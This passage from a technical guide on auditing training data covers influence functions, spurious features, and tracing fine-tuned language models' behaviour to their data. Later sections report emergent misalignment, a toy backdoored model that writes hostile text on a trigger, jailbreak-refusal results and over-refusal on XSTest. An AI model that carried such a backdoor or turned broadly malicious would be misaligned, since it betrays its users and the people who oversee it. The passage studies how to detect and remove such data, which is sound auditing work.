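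The evidence is weaker for their repair method, which reweights the training examples to help chosen classes. They used it on four low-accuracy classes in the last pass through the CIFAR-10 data, and accuracy on all four rose from the previous pass. But three of the four also improved in a last pass without reweighting. Compared with that ordinary pass, reweighting did better on two classes and worse on the other two, with an average gain of about half a percentage point.

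### Four weaknesses and their repairs

The table lists the signs of four common weaknesses. None is conclusive by itself, and a slice can have several causes.

| Weakness | Scores | Distances | Inspection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Removing the cluster lowers the error on similar test examples with correct labels. | Many members are on the wrong side of the boundary, unless the model has learned the wrong labels. | A second annotator disagrees with the recorded labels. | Correct the labels. |
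| Too little data for a subgroup | Removing the subgroup's small cluster raises its error sharply, and no other cluster does it much harm. | The subgroup's test examples are misclassified or close to the boundary. | The labels are right, but there are few similar training examples. | Collect more examples of the subgroup, or give the existing ones more weight. |
| Spurious feature | A large cluster helps test examples that fit the usual pattern and harms those that break it. | Changing only the feature moves inputs across the boundary. | The feature often occurs with one class but has nothing to do with the task. | Add examples that break the pattern, give them more weight, or remove the feature. |
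| Class overlap | Clusters help one class and harm another. | Members of both classes crowd around the boundary. | Experts disagree, or can't decide from the input. | Add more informative measurements, or refer these cases to a person. |

Wrong labels are hardest to detect when they are systematic. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (2020) tested this by corrupting 30% to 70% of the training records of one type. At high rates of corruption the model learned the wrong labels, so searching for records with a large training loss worked poorly. Ranking records by their effect on a user's complaint about the model's results worked better. A cluster of systematically mislabelled records can lie on a plateau with apparently healthy margins, and only correctly labelled test examples will reveal the problem.

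Correcting labels can help even when the training method tolerates label errors. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2022) replaced the most suspicious labels with correct ones and improved the test accuracy of two methods designed for noisy labels. An auditor can judge whether a ranking saves annotators work by using a measure from *DataPerf* (2022), a set of benchmarks for improving data. The measure is the share of the training data that annotators must inspect and correct before a retrained model reaches 95% of the accuracy it would have with clean data.

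A shortage of data and a spurious feature are easy to confuse, because examples that break a spurious pattern are usually rare. When the feature is the problem, the common examples push the model towards the wrong answer on the rare ones. An auditor can test this by giving the common examples less weight and retraining. If the error on the rare examples falls, the model was probably relying on the feature. If it stays the same, the model probably needs more of the rare examples.

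Deleting a harmful cluster is most clearly a mistake when the harm comes from a spurious feature. Wang and colleagues trained a model to estimate age groups from X-rays, after adding an artificial mark to every training image of people in mid-puberty. The test images had no mark, and the worst slice consisted of mid-puberty images. About 80% of its opponents were marked training images from the same class. The model had learned from these images to look for the mark, but they were also its only examples of mid-puberty. Deleting them all would leave the model unable to recognise the class, whereas adding unmarked images or erasing the marks would address the cause.

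Errors from a model that is too simple can be mistaken for class overlap. In the second artificial dataset of Nahin and colleagues, a curved boundary might have separated the classes, but the logistic regression could only fit a straight one. An auditor should therefore train a more flexible model on the same data before concluding that the classes overlap. If that model no longer makes the errors on held-out data, the developers need to change the model rather than the data.

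### Sorting mixed errors automatically

Real training data often contain several kinds of error at once. *DeMix* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to tell them apart. Its input is a training example's influence vector, which lists the example's estimated influence on each validation example. The vector can distinguish an example that does a little harm across the whole validation set from one that does a lot of harm in one part of it, which the sum of the influences can't do.

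They describe a typical pattern for each kind of error:

- A mislabelled example harms validation examples with similar features and the correct label, and has little effect on the rest.
- An example with wrong input values, such as a record whose sex and family relationship contradict each other, has an erratic influence on validation examples very close to the boundary and little influence on others.
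- An example from a group that breaks a spurious pattern strongly affects validation examples from the same group.

To teach the classifier these patterns, Deng and colleagues add known errors to training data. They compute each influence vector with different validation subsets and models, and train the classifier to ignore the resulting differences. Across 11 tasks, including tabular prediction, recommendation and language model fine-tuning, they report a 22.61% improvement in identifying errors over earlier methods. Repairing the data improved model performance by 9.32%.

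Artificial errors may not resemble real ones, so an auditor needs to check the classifier's outputs by hand. DeMix also flags correct examples from rare groups, because they are a sign of a spurious correlation. It gives these examples more weight during repair, and an auditor who deleted every flagged example as an error would make the problem worse. DeMix diagnoses single examples, but averaging their influence vectors would be a natural way to diagnose whole clusters.

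### Confirming a diagnosis

A diagnosis is a prediction about what will happen when the data change. The auditor can test it as follows:

1. Write down the target, the planned change to the data, and the expected direction and size of the effect.
2. Make the change, for example by correcting a cluster's labels, removing it or adding similar examples.
3. Retrain with several seeds, both with and without the change.
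4. Make the same kind of change to random groups of equal size and with the same mix of labels, and retrain again.
5. Compare the results on held-out examples that played no part in finding the slice, and check that the error elsewhere hasn't risen.

Suppose an auditor suspects that 500 training scans from one clinic are causing errors on a slice, and has 200 fresh test scans from that slice. Removing the 500 scans lowers the error rate on the slice by 7 percentage points. Removing a random group of 500 scans instead lowers it by an average of 0.2 points across 20 such groups, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Removing the clinic's scans therefore lowers the error rate by 6.8 points more than removing random scans does, a difference of about 7.6 standard deviations.

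If the results for random groups follow a normal distribution, a difference this large is practically impossible by chance. Without that assumption, the auditor can only rank the effect of removing the clinic's scans against the effects of the 20 random removals. The clinic's effect is the largest of the 21, which would happen by chance 1 time in 21, or about 5%.

The standard deviation of 0.9 doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 200 test scans. A fall of 7 points is 14 fewer errors, which could come from the new model correcting 20 errors and making 6 new ones. In that case the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the error rate for all scans of this kind probably falls by between 2 and 12 points.

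Removing the scans shows that they harm the classifier, but not why. If wrong labels are the cause, correcting them should help at least as much as removing the scans. If it doesn't, the auditor should look for another cause, such as a mark left by the clinic's scanner.

Auditors need fresh test data because they choose slices for their high error rates, and some of those rates are high by chance. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% on every kind of input, and an auditor divides the test set into 50 slices of 20 examples. There is an 89% chance that at least one slice has an error rate of 25% or more. On new examples of the same kind, that slice's error rate would fall back to about 10% without any change to the model.

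The auditor also shouldn't use the original model's errors to decide which fresh examples belong to the slice. If the slice contains only examples that the original model misclassified, a retrained model can't do worse on it. It is safer to define the slice by properties of the input, such as the clinic or the patient's age.

### Testing many clusters

Testing many clusters raises the risk of a false finding, as does trying many partitions. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk by the number of tests, so with 20 clusters, a 5% risk becomes 0.25% per cluster. An auditor who counts random removals needs at least 399 of them to reach 0.25%.

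It takes less work to choose a few clusters with the existing test data, then confirm them with fresh data and new training runs. With three clusters, the significance threshold is about 1.7% for each, and reaching it takes 59 random removals. The same removals can work for all three if the clusters are similar in size and label mix.

If the auditor searches for the most damaging group instead of fixing the clusters in advance, random groups are too weak a comparison because the search itself inflates the effect. The same is true of clusters drawn from scores. For linear regression, *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) provides a test of whether the most influential set of k examples changes a result more than the most influential set in ordinary data would be expected to.

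The test relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. If k stays fixed while the dataset grows, and the data contain extreme values often enough, the largest influence follows a Fréchet distribution, under which enormous values are not very rare. If k grows slowly with the data, or extreme values are rare, it follows the better-behaved Gumbel distribution. To estimate the distribution, one divides the remaining data into blocks, finds the largest influence in each block, and adjusts for the fact that the full dataset offers more sets to choose from. Under the Gumbel distribution, the chance of an influence of at least δ is

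1 − exp(−exp(−(δ − a)/b)),

where a and b are the estimated location and scale.

One example is a disputed finding that rugged terrain has benefited African economies. Leaving out the Seychelles and Lesotho changes the estimate by 0.046. With a = 0.036 and b = 0.007, the chance of a change at least this large is about 21%, so it isn't unusual. Leaving out only the Seychelles changes the estimate by 0.077, and the chance of a change at least that large is below 0.1%.

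A large effect can still be within normal variation. In data on 20,800 law students, removing 77 people reversed the sign of a coefficient, but the test did not find this excessive. Removing a different set of 17 people had a smaller effect, but it was unusually large for so few people (p = 0.019).

Konrad and Kuschnig recommend investigating an excessively influential set and reporting the results with and without it. They would consider excluding it if it reflects measurement errors or irrelevant outliers. In a dataset of 1,295 sparrows, for example, a single bird hid a clear relationship between two body measurements, possibly because someone had entered its values in the wrong columns.

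The test accounts for the search over all sets of a given size, but an auditor who tries several sizes or coefficients still needs to correct for multiple tests. The test doesn't cover classifiers or neural networks, but for these the auditor can split the test data in two, as with partitions that depend on scores.

### When the model's owner computes the scores

An outside auditor may have to rely on influence scores from the company that trained the model. The company could have a reason to distort them, for instance if it pays suppliers according to their data's influence. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that the company can do so by choosing slightly different model weights that give the desired scores and almost the same test accuracy, without altering the data or the influence formula.

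The attack was tested on linear classifiers that used image representations from a fixed network. The goal was to move each of 50 randomly chosen training images to first place in the influence ranking. With a loss of at most 3 percentage points in accuracy, the attack succeeded for 64% of the images on CIFAR-10, 74% on Caltech-101 and 88% on a dataset of pets. It assumes that the company controls training and knows which test set will be used for the scores. It was less reliable when the scores came from a different test set.

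In a cruder attack, the company multiplies all the weights of a logistic regression by a constant. This leaves every predicted class unchanged but also multiplies the margins, which strongly affect influence. For examples with margins of 1 and 2, the gradient factors are 0.269 and 0.119, a ratio of about 2. If the company multiplies the weights by 5, the margins become 5 and 10, and the ratio rises to about 147. Examples close to the boundary then dominate the ranking, and an auditor could mistake this for a property of the data. Yadav and colleagues used the distorted scores to reweight training data in a procedure meant to make a second model fairer. The attack changed the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions by up to 16%.

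The company can't obtain every ranking it might want. In a simple dataset that Yadav and colleagues construct, one training example is identical to the test example, and another has the opposite input but the same label. The first always helps and the second always harms, whatever the weights of the logistic regression, so no choice of model can reverse their order.

If the company invents the scores, an auditor who knows the model's weights can often detect this without seeing the training data. A training example's influence on a test example is the test example's gradient multiplied by a vector that depends only on the training example and the model. In a model with two parameters, suppose a training example's reported influence is 3 on a test example with gradient (1, 0) and −1 on one with gradient (0, 1). Its influence on a test example with gradient (2, 1) must then be 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

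A model with d parameters needs d suitable test examples to determine the vector, and more to check it. This is practical for a tabular model with a hundred features, but much less so for the image classifiers in the experiments, which had at least 76,000 parameters. A company could also pass the check by inventing one vector for each training example and calculating all its scores from these vectors. The check does not detect a manipulated model whose scores the company calculates honestly.

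Yadav and colleagues suggest defending against manipulated models with a cryptographic proof that the company trained the model as it claims, or with a check that the model is at a minimum of the training loss, as the influence formula assumes. Multiplying the weights of a fully trained logistic regression by a constant normally moves it away from the minimum, so this check should reveal the cruder attack. The check is less informative for a deep network, which may not have reached a minimum even after honest training.

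An auditor with access to the training data and code can retrain the model independently and repeat the scoring. A ranking that depends on specially chosen weights is unlikely to recur. Measuring impact by retraining avoids using the company's weights, but the auditor still has to trust that the company supplied the data it trained on.

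## Auditing fine-tuned language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step is a classification in which the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, more than 150,000 in some models, and picks one of the most likely. But an answer can take hundreds of steps, and most boundaries between tokens don't matter to an auditor, who rarely cares whether a refusal begins with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". No single boundary separates refusing from answering, or safe advice from dangerous advice.

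Developers first pre-train a language model on a vast amount of text and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of prompts with suitable responses. The fine-tuning data is easier to audit because there is less of it and a fine-tuning run is short. The auditor should also measure the target on the model before fine-tuning, since the fine-tuning data can't be the original source of something the model already did.

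### Choosing a target for text

The simplest target is the loss on a set of chosen responses. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) studied how often models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They collected 300 test questions, most of them about things nobody knows or based on a false premise, along with responses that decline to answer. Their target is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to these responses, which can be used in the influence formula because it varies smoothly with the parameters. But a model can decline in quite different words, and the target may not capture these refusals.

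An auditor can instead have a second language model rate the answers, for example from 0 to 100 for malice. These ratings are closer to what the auditor wants to know, but they provide no gradient for the influence formula. The auditor can estimate the scores with a smooth target and use the ratings to check the retrained models.

For a behaviour with two outcomes, repeated sampling gives a rough equivalent of the margin. If the model refuses a request in 12 of 20 samples, the log-odds of refusal are log(12/8) = 0.41. If it refuses in 19 of 20, the log-odds are log(19/1) = 2.94. A value near zero marks a borderline request, but it doesn't measure how much the request would have to change for the other outcome to become more likely.

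### Influence on a concept

The loss on a single response has another drawback, which is that the training examples with the highest influence often just share words with it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore measure the trait inside the model. They represent a concept such as "evil" by a direction **v** in the activations of one layer. One way to get such a direction is a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to tell activations with the concept from activations without it. The procedure is as follows:

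1. Let the fine-tuned model answer test prompts, and select the answers that show the trait most strongly.
2. Compute how active the concept is on these answers, c(θ) = **v**ᵀ**a**(θ), where **a** is the activation at the chosen layer.
3. Take the gradient of c with respect to the parameters.
4. Use this gradient in the influence formula in place of the gradient of the loss, which gives (1/n) ∇cᵀH⁻¹g for a training example with gradient g.

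A negative score means removing the example should weaken the concept. Kowal and colleagues approximate H⁻¹ with EK-FAC, a common method that treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature matrix from two much smaller matrices.

To get from single examples to groups, they use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that turns an activation **a** into a much longer list of numbers **s**, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from the list:

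**s** = max(0, E**a** + **b**), **â** = D**s** + **d**.

In the standard version, training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants **b** and **d** to make |**a** − **â**|² small, with a penalty that keeps most entries of **s** at zero. Each entry of **s** is a feature. Many features are active only on texts that have something in common, such as legal terms, and researchers name these features by reading those texts.

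All training examples that activate a feature above a threshold form a group, and the group's score is the sum of its members' influences. An example can activate several features, so the groups overlap and their scores can't be added to get a total for the dataset. Kowal and colleagues took the features from a Gemma model, although they were auditing a Qwen model. Their groups therefore contain texts that share a feature in Gemma, which may differ from the features Qwen uses.

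They illustrate the method with a fine-tuned model's violent answer to a question about revenge. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence ranked groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality highest, and nearly all of the influence in these groups came from the malicious training examples. Its top score was almost 2,000 times as large as the top score from ordinary influence functions, but this ratio means little because Concept Influence measures a change in an activation and ordinary influence functions measure a change in a loss. Doubling the length of **v** would also double the Concept Influence score.

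### Removing misaligned data

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow field makes a model behave badly in general. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school maths problems. Each dataset contained equal numbers of good and bad examples. They ranked the examples by influence on the "evil" trait, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, fine-tuned again and had another language model rate the result.

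Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the "evil" rating on all four datasets, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on each. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on all of them. For insecure code, the rating rose from about 1% to about 10%.

This last result is not very surprising, because half of the full dataset consisted of good examples. A subset of mostly bad examples would probably give a higher rating even if the method had picked the bad ones at random. To test whether a few examples cause most of the harm, an auditor should compare the top-scoring bad examples with an equal number of randomly chosen bad ones.

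The researchers repeated the removal test on the dataset of opinions, this time removing whole feature groups in order of influence until they reached a given share of the data. Concept Influence again beat ordinary influence functions, mainly when they removed between 25% and 80% of the examples. But the groups are so coarse that the top 20% contained 70% of the training examples. An auditor could not remove all of those groups and keep a useful dataset.

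The method can also help when nobody knows what the bad behaviour looks like. In a toy experiment, a model with 33 million parameters had learned through fine-tuning to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers looked for features that had emerged only through this fine-tuning, without using knowledge of the trigger. They then scored the training data by its influence on those features. The ranking separated the examples with the trigger from the clean ones well, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946 (1 is perfect).

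### Faster scores from probes

Kowal and colleagues show how to simplify Concept Influence until only a dot product is left. By the chain rule, the gradient of the concept is Jᵀ**v**, where J describes how the activation on the test answer changes with the parameters. Likewise, a training example's gradient is J′ᵀ**r**, where J′ is the corresponding matrix for the training example and **r** is the gradient of its loss with respect to the activation. Leaving out H⁻¹ and the factor 1/n turns the score into

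**v**ᵀJJ′ᵀ**r**.

Replacing JJ′ᵀ by the identity matrix leaves **v**ᵀ**r**. Training moves the activation in the direction −**r**, which is assumed to be roughly the direction from the activation on the model's own response to the activation on the training response. Subtracting the first activation from the second and taking the dot product with **v** gives the projection difference. The vector filter omits the model's own response and scores an example by the concept's activation on the training response alone. Both scores have the opposite sign to the removal score, so a high value marks an example that should strengthen the concept.

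The vector filter and the projection difference can rank examples differently. Suppose the concept's activation is 3.0 on one training response and 2.8 on the model's own response to the same prompt, and that for a second example the values are 2.0 and 0.5. The vector filter ranks the first example higher (3.0 against 2.0), although the model already answers that prompt in nearly the same way. The projection difference ranks the second higher (1.5 against 0.2).

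| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | 142 s |
| Vector filter | 57 s |

The times for the first two methods leave out the computation of the inverse Hessian, so the real gap in speed is wider. The fast methods also need only the original model, so developers can use them to screen data before fine-tuning. These methods did well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test prompts, as with opinions and medical advice. On the maths data, which have little to do with malice, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the bad examples.

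On a real dataset of conversations with an assistant, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the full dataset raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to about 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" rating of 0.8. The lower "evil" rating may come partly from training on less data.

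### Covariances instead of an inverse Hessian

The Bayesian influence functions of Kreer and colleagues replace the inverse Hessian with a measurement. They consider many slightly altered versions of the trained model, with parameters w near the trained parameters θ̂. A version's probability is proportional to

exp(−Σ ℓᵢ(w) − (γ/2)|w − θ̂|²),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i. Versions that fit the training data badly or lie far from θ̂ are unlikely. A larger γ keeps the versions closer together.

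Now let f̄ be the average of the target f over this distribution, and multiply example i's loss by a weight β, which is normally 1. Differentiating f̄ with respect to β gives −Cov(ℓᵢ, f). Removing the example means lowering β from 1 to 0, so the estimated impact is

Cov(ℓᵢ, f).

When f is the loss on a test example, a positive covariance means that the versions of the model that do badly on the training example also tend to do badly on the test example, so the training example helps. If the loss is well behaved and the model has plenty of data, the leading term of the covariance equals the ordinary damped influence estimate, with γ as the damping.

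The procedure for estimating the covariance is:

1. Start from the trained parameters.
2. Take a small gradient step on a random batch of training data, with a pull back towards θ̂, and add random noise to every parameter.
3. Record the loss on every training example and the value of every target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds of times, run several such chains, and compute the covariances between the recorded values.

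A cluster's estimate is the covariance of its summed loss with the target, so an auditor who stores the losses can score any partition without running the model again. But this covariance is the sum of the covariances for the individual examples, so the estimate, like the ordinary one, leaves out interactions between examples.

It also still extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in weight to complete removal. In the earlier example of fitting a mean to five values, the covariance with γ = 0 is −0.98, close to the ordinary estimate of −1 and about twice the true change.

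The Bayesian method's running time depends mainly on the amount of data, because each repetition computes the loss on every training and test example. For an image network with 2 million parameters, EK-FAC was about five times faster. For the largest language models tested, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster, because EK-FAC first has to estimate and invert the curvature of every layer. That comparison used only 400 training texts, 18 test queries and 2,000 repetitions. With 50,000 training examples, 2,000 repetitions would require 100 million loss computations for the training data alone.

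Kreer and colleagues tested the scores by training 100 models on random subsets and comparing predicted with actual test losses. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method performed about as well as EK-FAC, and slightly better when the pool of training data was small. The results varied considerably between random seeds.

For language models the results were worse. On Pythia-14M, a very small model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the Bayesian method achieved a rank correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for simply multiplying gradients. Its score was the best from a wide search over settings such as γ and the step size. The researchers expect better sampling to close the gap, but for now an auditor of a fine-tuned language model has little reason to prefer the Bayesian method unless EK-FAC is too slow.

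### Which layers to use

Auditors of large models often save computation by using gradients from only some layers. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues recommended the first layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers called embeddings. They argued that in other layers, the gradients of different training examples largely cancel, so a parameter barely changes during training even though it contributes a lot to the influence scores.

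Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this advice on four models. They mislabeled some of the training examples in eight language tasks, fine-tuned the models, and scored the examples with different layers and estimators. They then removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores and fine-tuned again, with 10 seeds for each combination. The amount of gradient cancellation in a layer had little or no correlation with the models' accuracy after filtering with that layer's scores.

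| Model | Best layers | Number of layers | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 18–23 | 24 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 4–7 | 16 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 7–13 | 28 | not reported |
| Mistral 7B | 8–15 | 32 | 0.71 |

All four rows are for DataInf, a fast approximation of the influence formula, and the layers are numbered from 0. On Mistral, the best layers led to accuracies 10–15% higher than the worst layer, which was usually the final classification layer. On Llama, removing a random 30% of the data also won 0.64 of its comparisons, so the influence scores were no use there, which an auditor would have missed by comparing layers only with one another.

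Which layers seem best also depends on how the auditor combines the scores. Auditors usually average them over layers and test examples, but one extreme value can then cancel many moderate ones. If nine layers give a training example a score of −10 and one gives it 90, the average is 0. Vitel and Chhabra instead let every layer and test example vote, with k votes for the training example it ranks worst, k − 1 for the next, and so on. On Mistral, voting raised the share of comparisons won by DataInf on layers 0–7 from 0.69 to 0.84. It also moved the final layer from 12th to joint first place for TracIn, which ignores curvature. Voting made the results worse for a third estimator, the cosine of the angle between two gradients.

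Scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly with one another, so an auditor's shortlist may depend on which block of layers they use. Spreading the chosen layers across the whole network seems safer. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, scores from every fifth or sixth layer usually correlated above 0.9 with scores from all layers, but the correlations fell to 0.6–0.7 for the medical and maths data.

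To choose layers without retraining many times, an auditor can add known bad examples to the data, fine-tune once, and check which layers' scores rank those examples worst. In Vitel and Chhabra's tests, the share of bad examples caught this way correlated with final accuracy at 0.4 to 0.7 when they averaged the scores, and at up to 0.9 when they used voting. However, random label errors are easier to plant than a subtle bias in tone, and the layers that help find label errors may not help find that kind of bias.

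### Rewriting instead of removing

In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, removing influential data changed the model as intended. In July 2026, however, Rosser and Lee reported in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that filtering out the relevant training data had very little effect on most of the broad behaviours they studied in fine-tuned OLMo models. These behaviours included using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid.

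Luo and colleagues asked whether influence functions pick the wrong examples or whether removal is the wrong way to use them. For each of four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage declining to answer and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. They then fine-tuned new models, always with the data in the same order, after making one of these changes:

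- deleting the selected examples
- doubling their weight
- keeping the prompts but replacing the responses with ones that decline to answer
- keeping the prompts but replacing the responses with ones that encourage answering.

Deleting or reweighting the examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and was no better than doing the same to random examples. Trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting the examples' responses changed how often the models declined to answer, in the intended direction and by much more than rewriting random examples did.

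They repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table compares the examples that should most encourage refusal with random examples. Higher scores are better.

| Change | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
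| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

The benefit of choosing examples by influence varied by benchmark. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much damage as rewriting the selected ones, whereas on HarmBench it did about half as much. Rewriting the selected examples to refuse also lowered the score on XSTest, a test with harmless prompts that look dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model refuses too much. But its score on WildJailbreak's harmless requests rose from 0.644 to 0.764, so the evidence for excessive refusal is mixed.

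Rewriting works where deletion fails because many of the selected prompts contain unanswerable questions, whether or not the original response acknowledged this, and new responses teach the model directly how to handle them. Luo and colleagues also selected prompts by how strongly the model internally represented them as unanswerable. Rewriting the responses to these prompts to encourage answering worked about as well as it did for prompts selected by influence, but rewriting them to decline added little. They suggest this is because many of the original responses already declined to answer.

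Deletion may fail because the model can learn the same behaviour from the remaining 97.5% of the data, just as other clusters can make up for the loss of a redundant one. In the datasets of Kowal and colleagues, half of the examples were bad and deleting by rank could remove most of them, whereas Luo and colleagues deleted only a small share of an ordinary dataset. A reader who tried to replicate one of Rosser and Lee's results reported that removing bold type from the right training responses reduced the model's use of it. This quick, informal test changed the responses instead of deleting them.

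If rewriting a cluster of training examples changes the model's behaviour, the cluster is a good place to intervene, but it didn't necessarily cause the original behaviour. Rewriting also gives the examples new gradients, so the change doesn't show that the influence scores correctly predict the effect of removing the cluster. To establish a cause, the auditor still has to remove the cluster and retrain the model.

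### Stable regions in the activations

Language models appear to have their own version of plateaus and boundaries. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, followed up an observation in GPT-2 by Heimersheim and Mendel. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to. They changed it gradually from the values for one prompt to the values for another:

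1. Run the model on prompts A and B, and record the activations **a** and **b** after the first layer, at the last token.
2. Run the model on A again, but replace **a** by **a** + α(**b** − **a**), with α between 0 and 1.
3. Measure how far the activation after the last layer moves from its original value.
4. Repeat this for 50 values of α.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very". As α increased, the output barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. For similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, and they conclude that both prompts probably lie in the same region. This evidence is indirect because they divided each curve of output change by its final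 value, which hides how much the output changed overall.

With 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, the jump was sharper in larger models of the OLMo and Qwen2 families. In models with random weights, the curves were almost straight, and the jump appeared and grew sharper during training. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. When they changed the activations after the seventh layer instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

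The study compared prompts and did not link the regions to clusters of training data. An auditor could test for a link by interpolating between members of the same cluster and of different clusters. If the clusters match the regions, most jumps should occur between clusters. A more demanding test would be to remove a cluster, fine-tune again and check whether the region around its prompts has shrunk or merged with a neighbouring one.

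A stable region describes only the model's state just before it chooses one token, so two prompts in the same region can still lead to different answers if the model samples different words later. The auditor should therefore also rephrase the prompts in ordinary language and count how often the behaviour changes.
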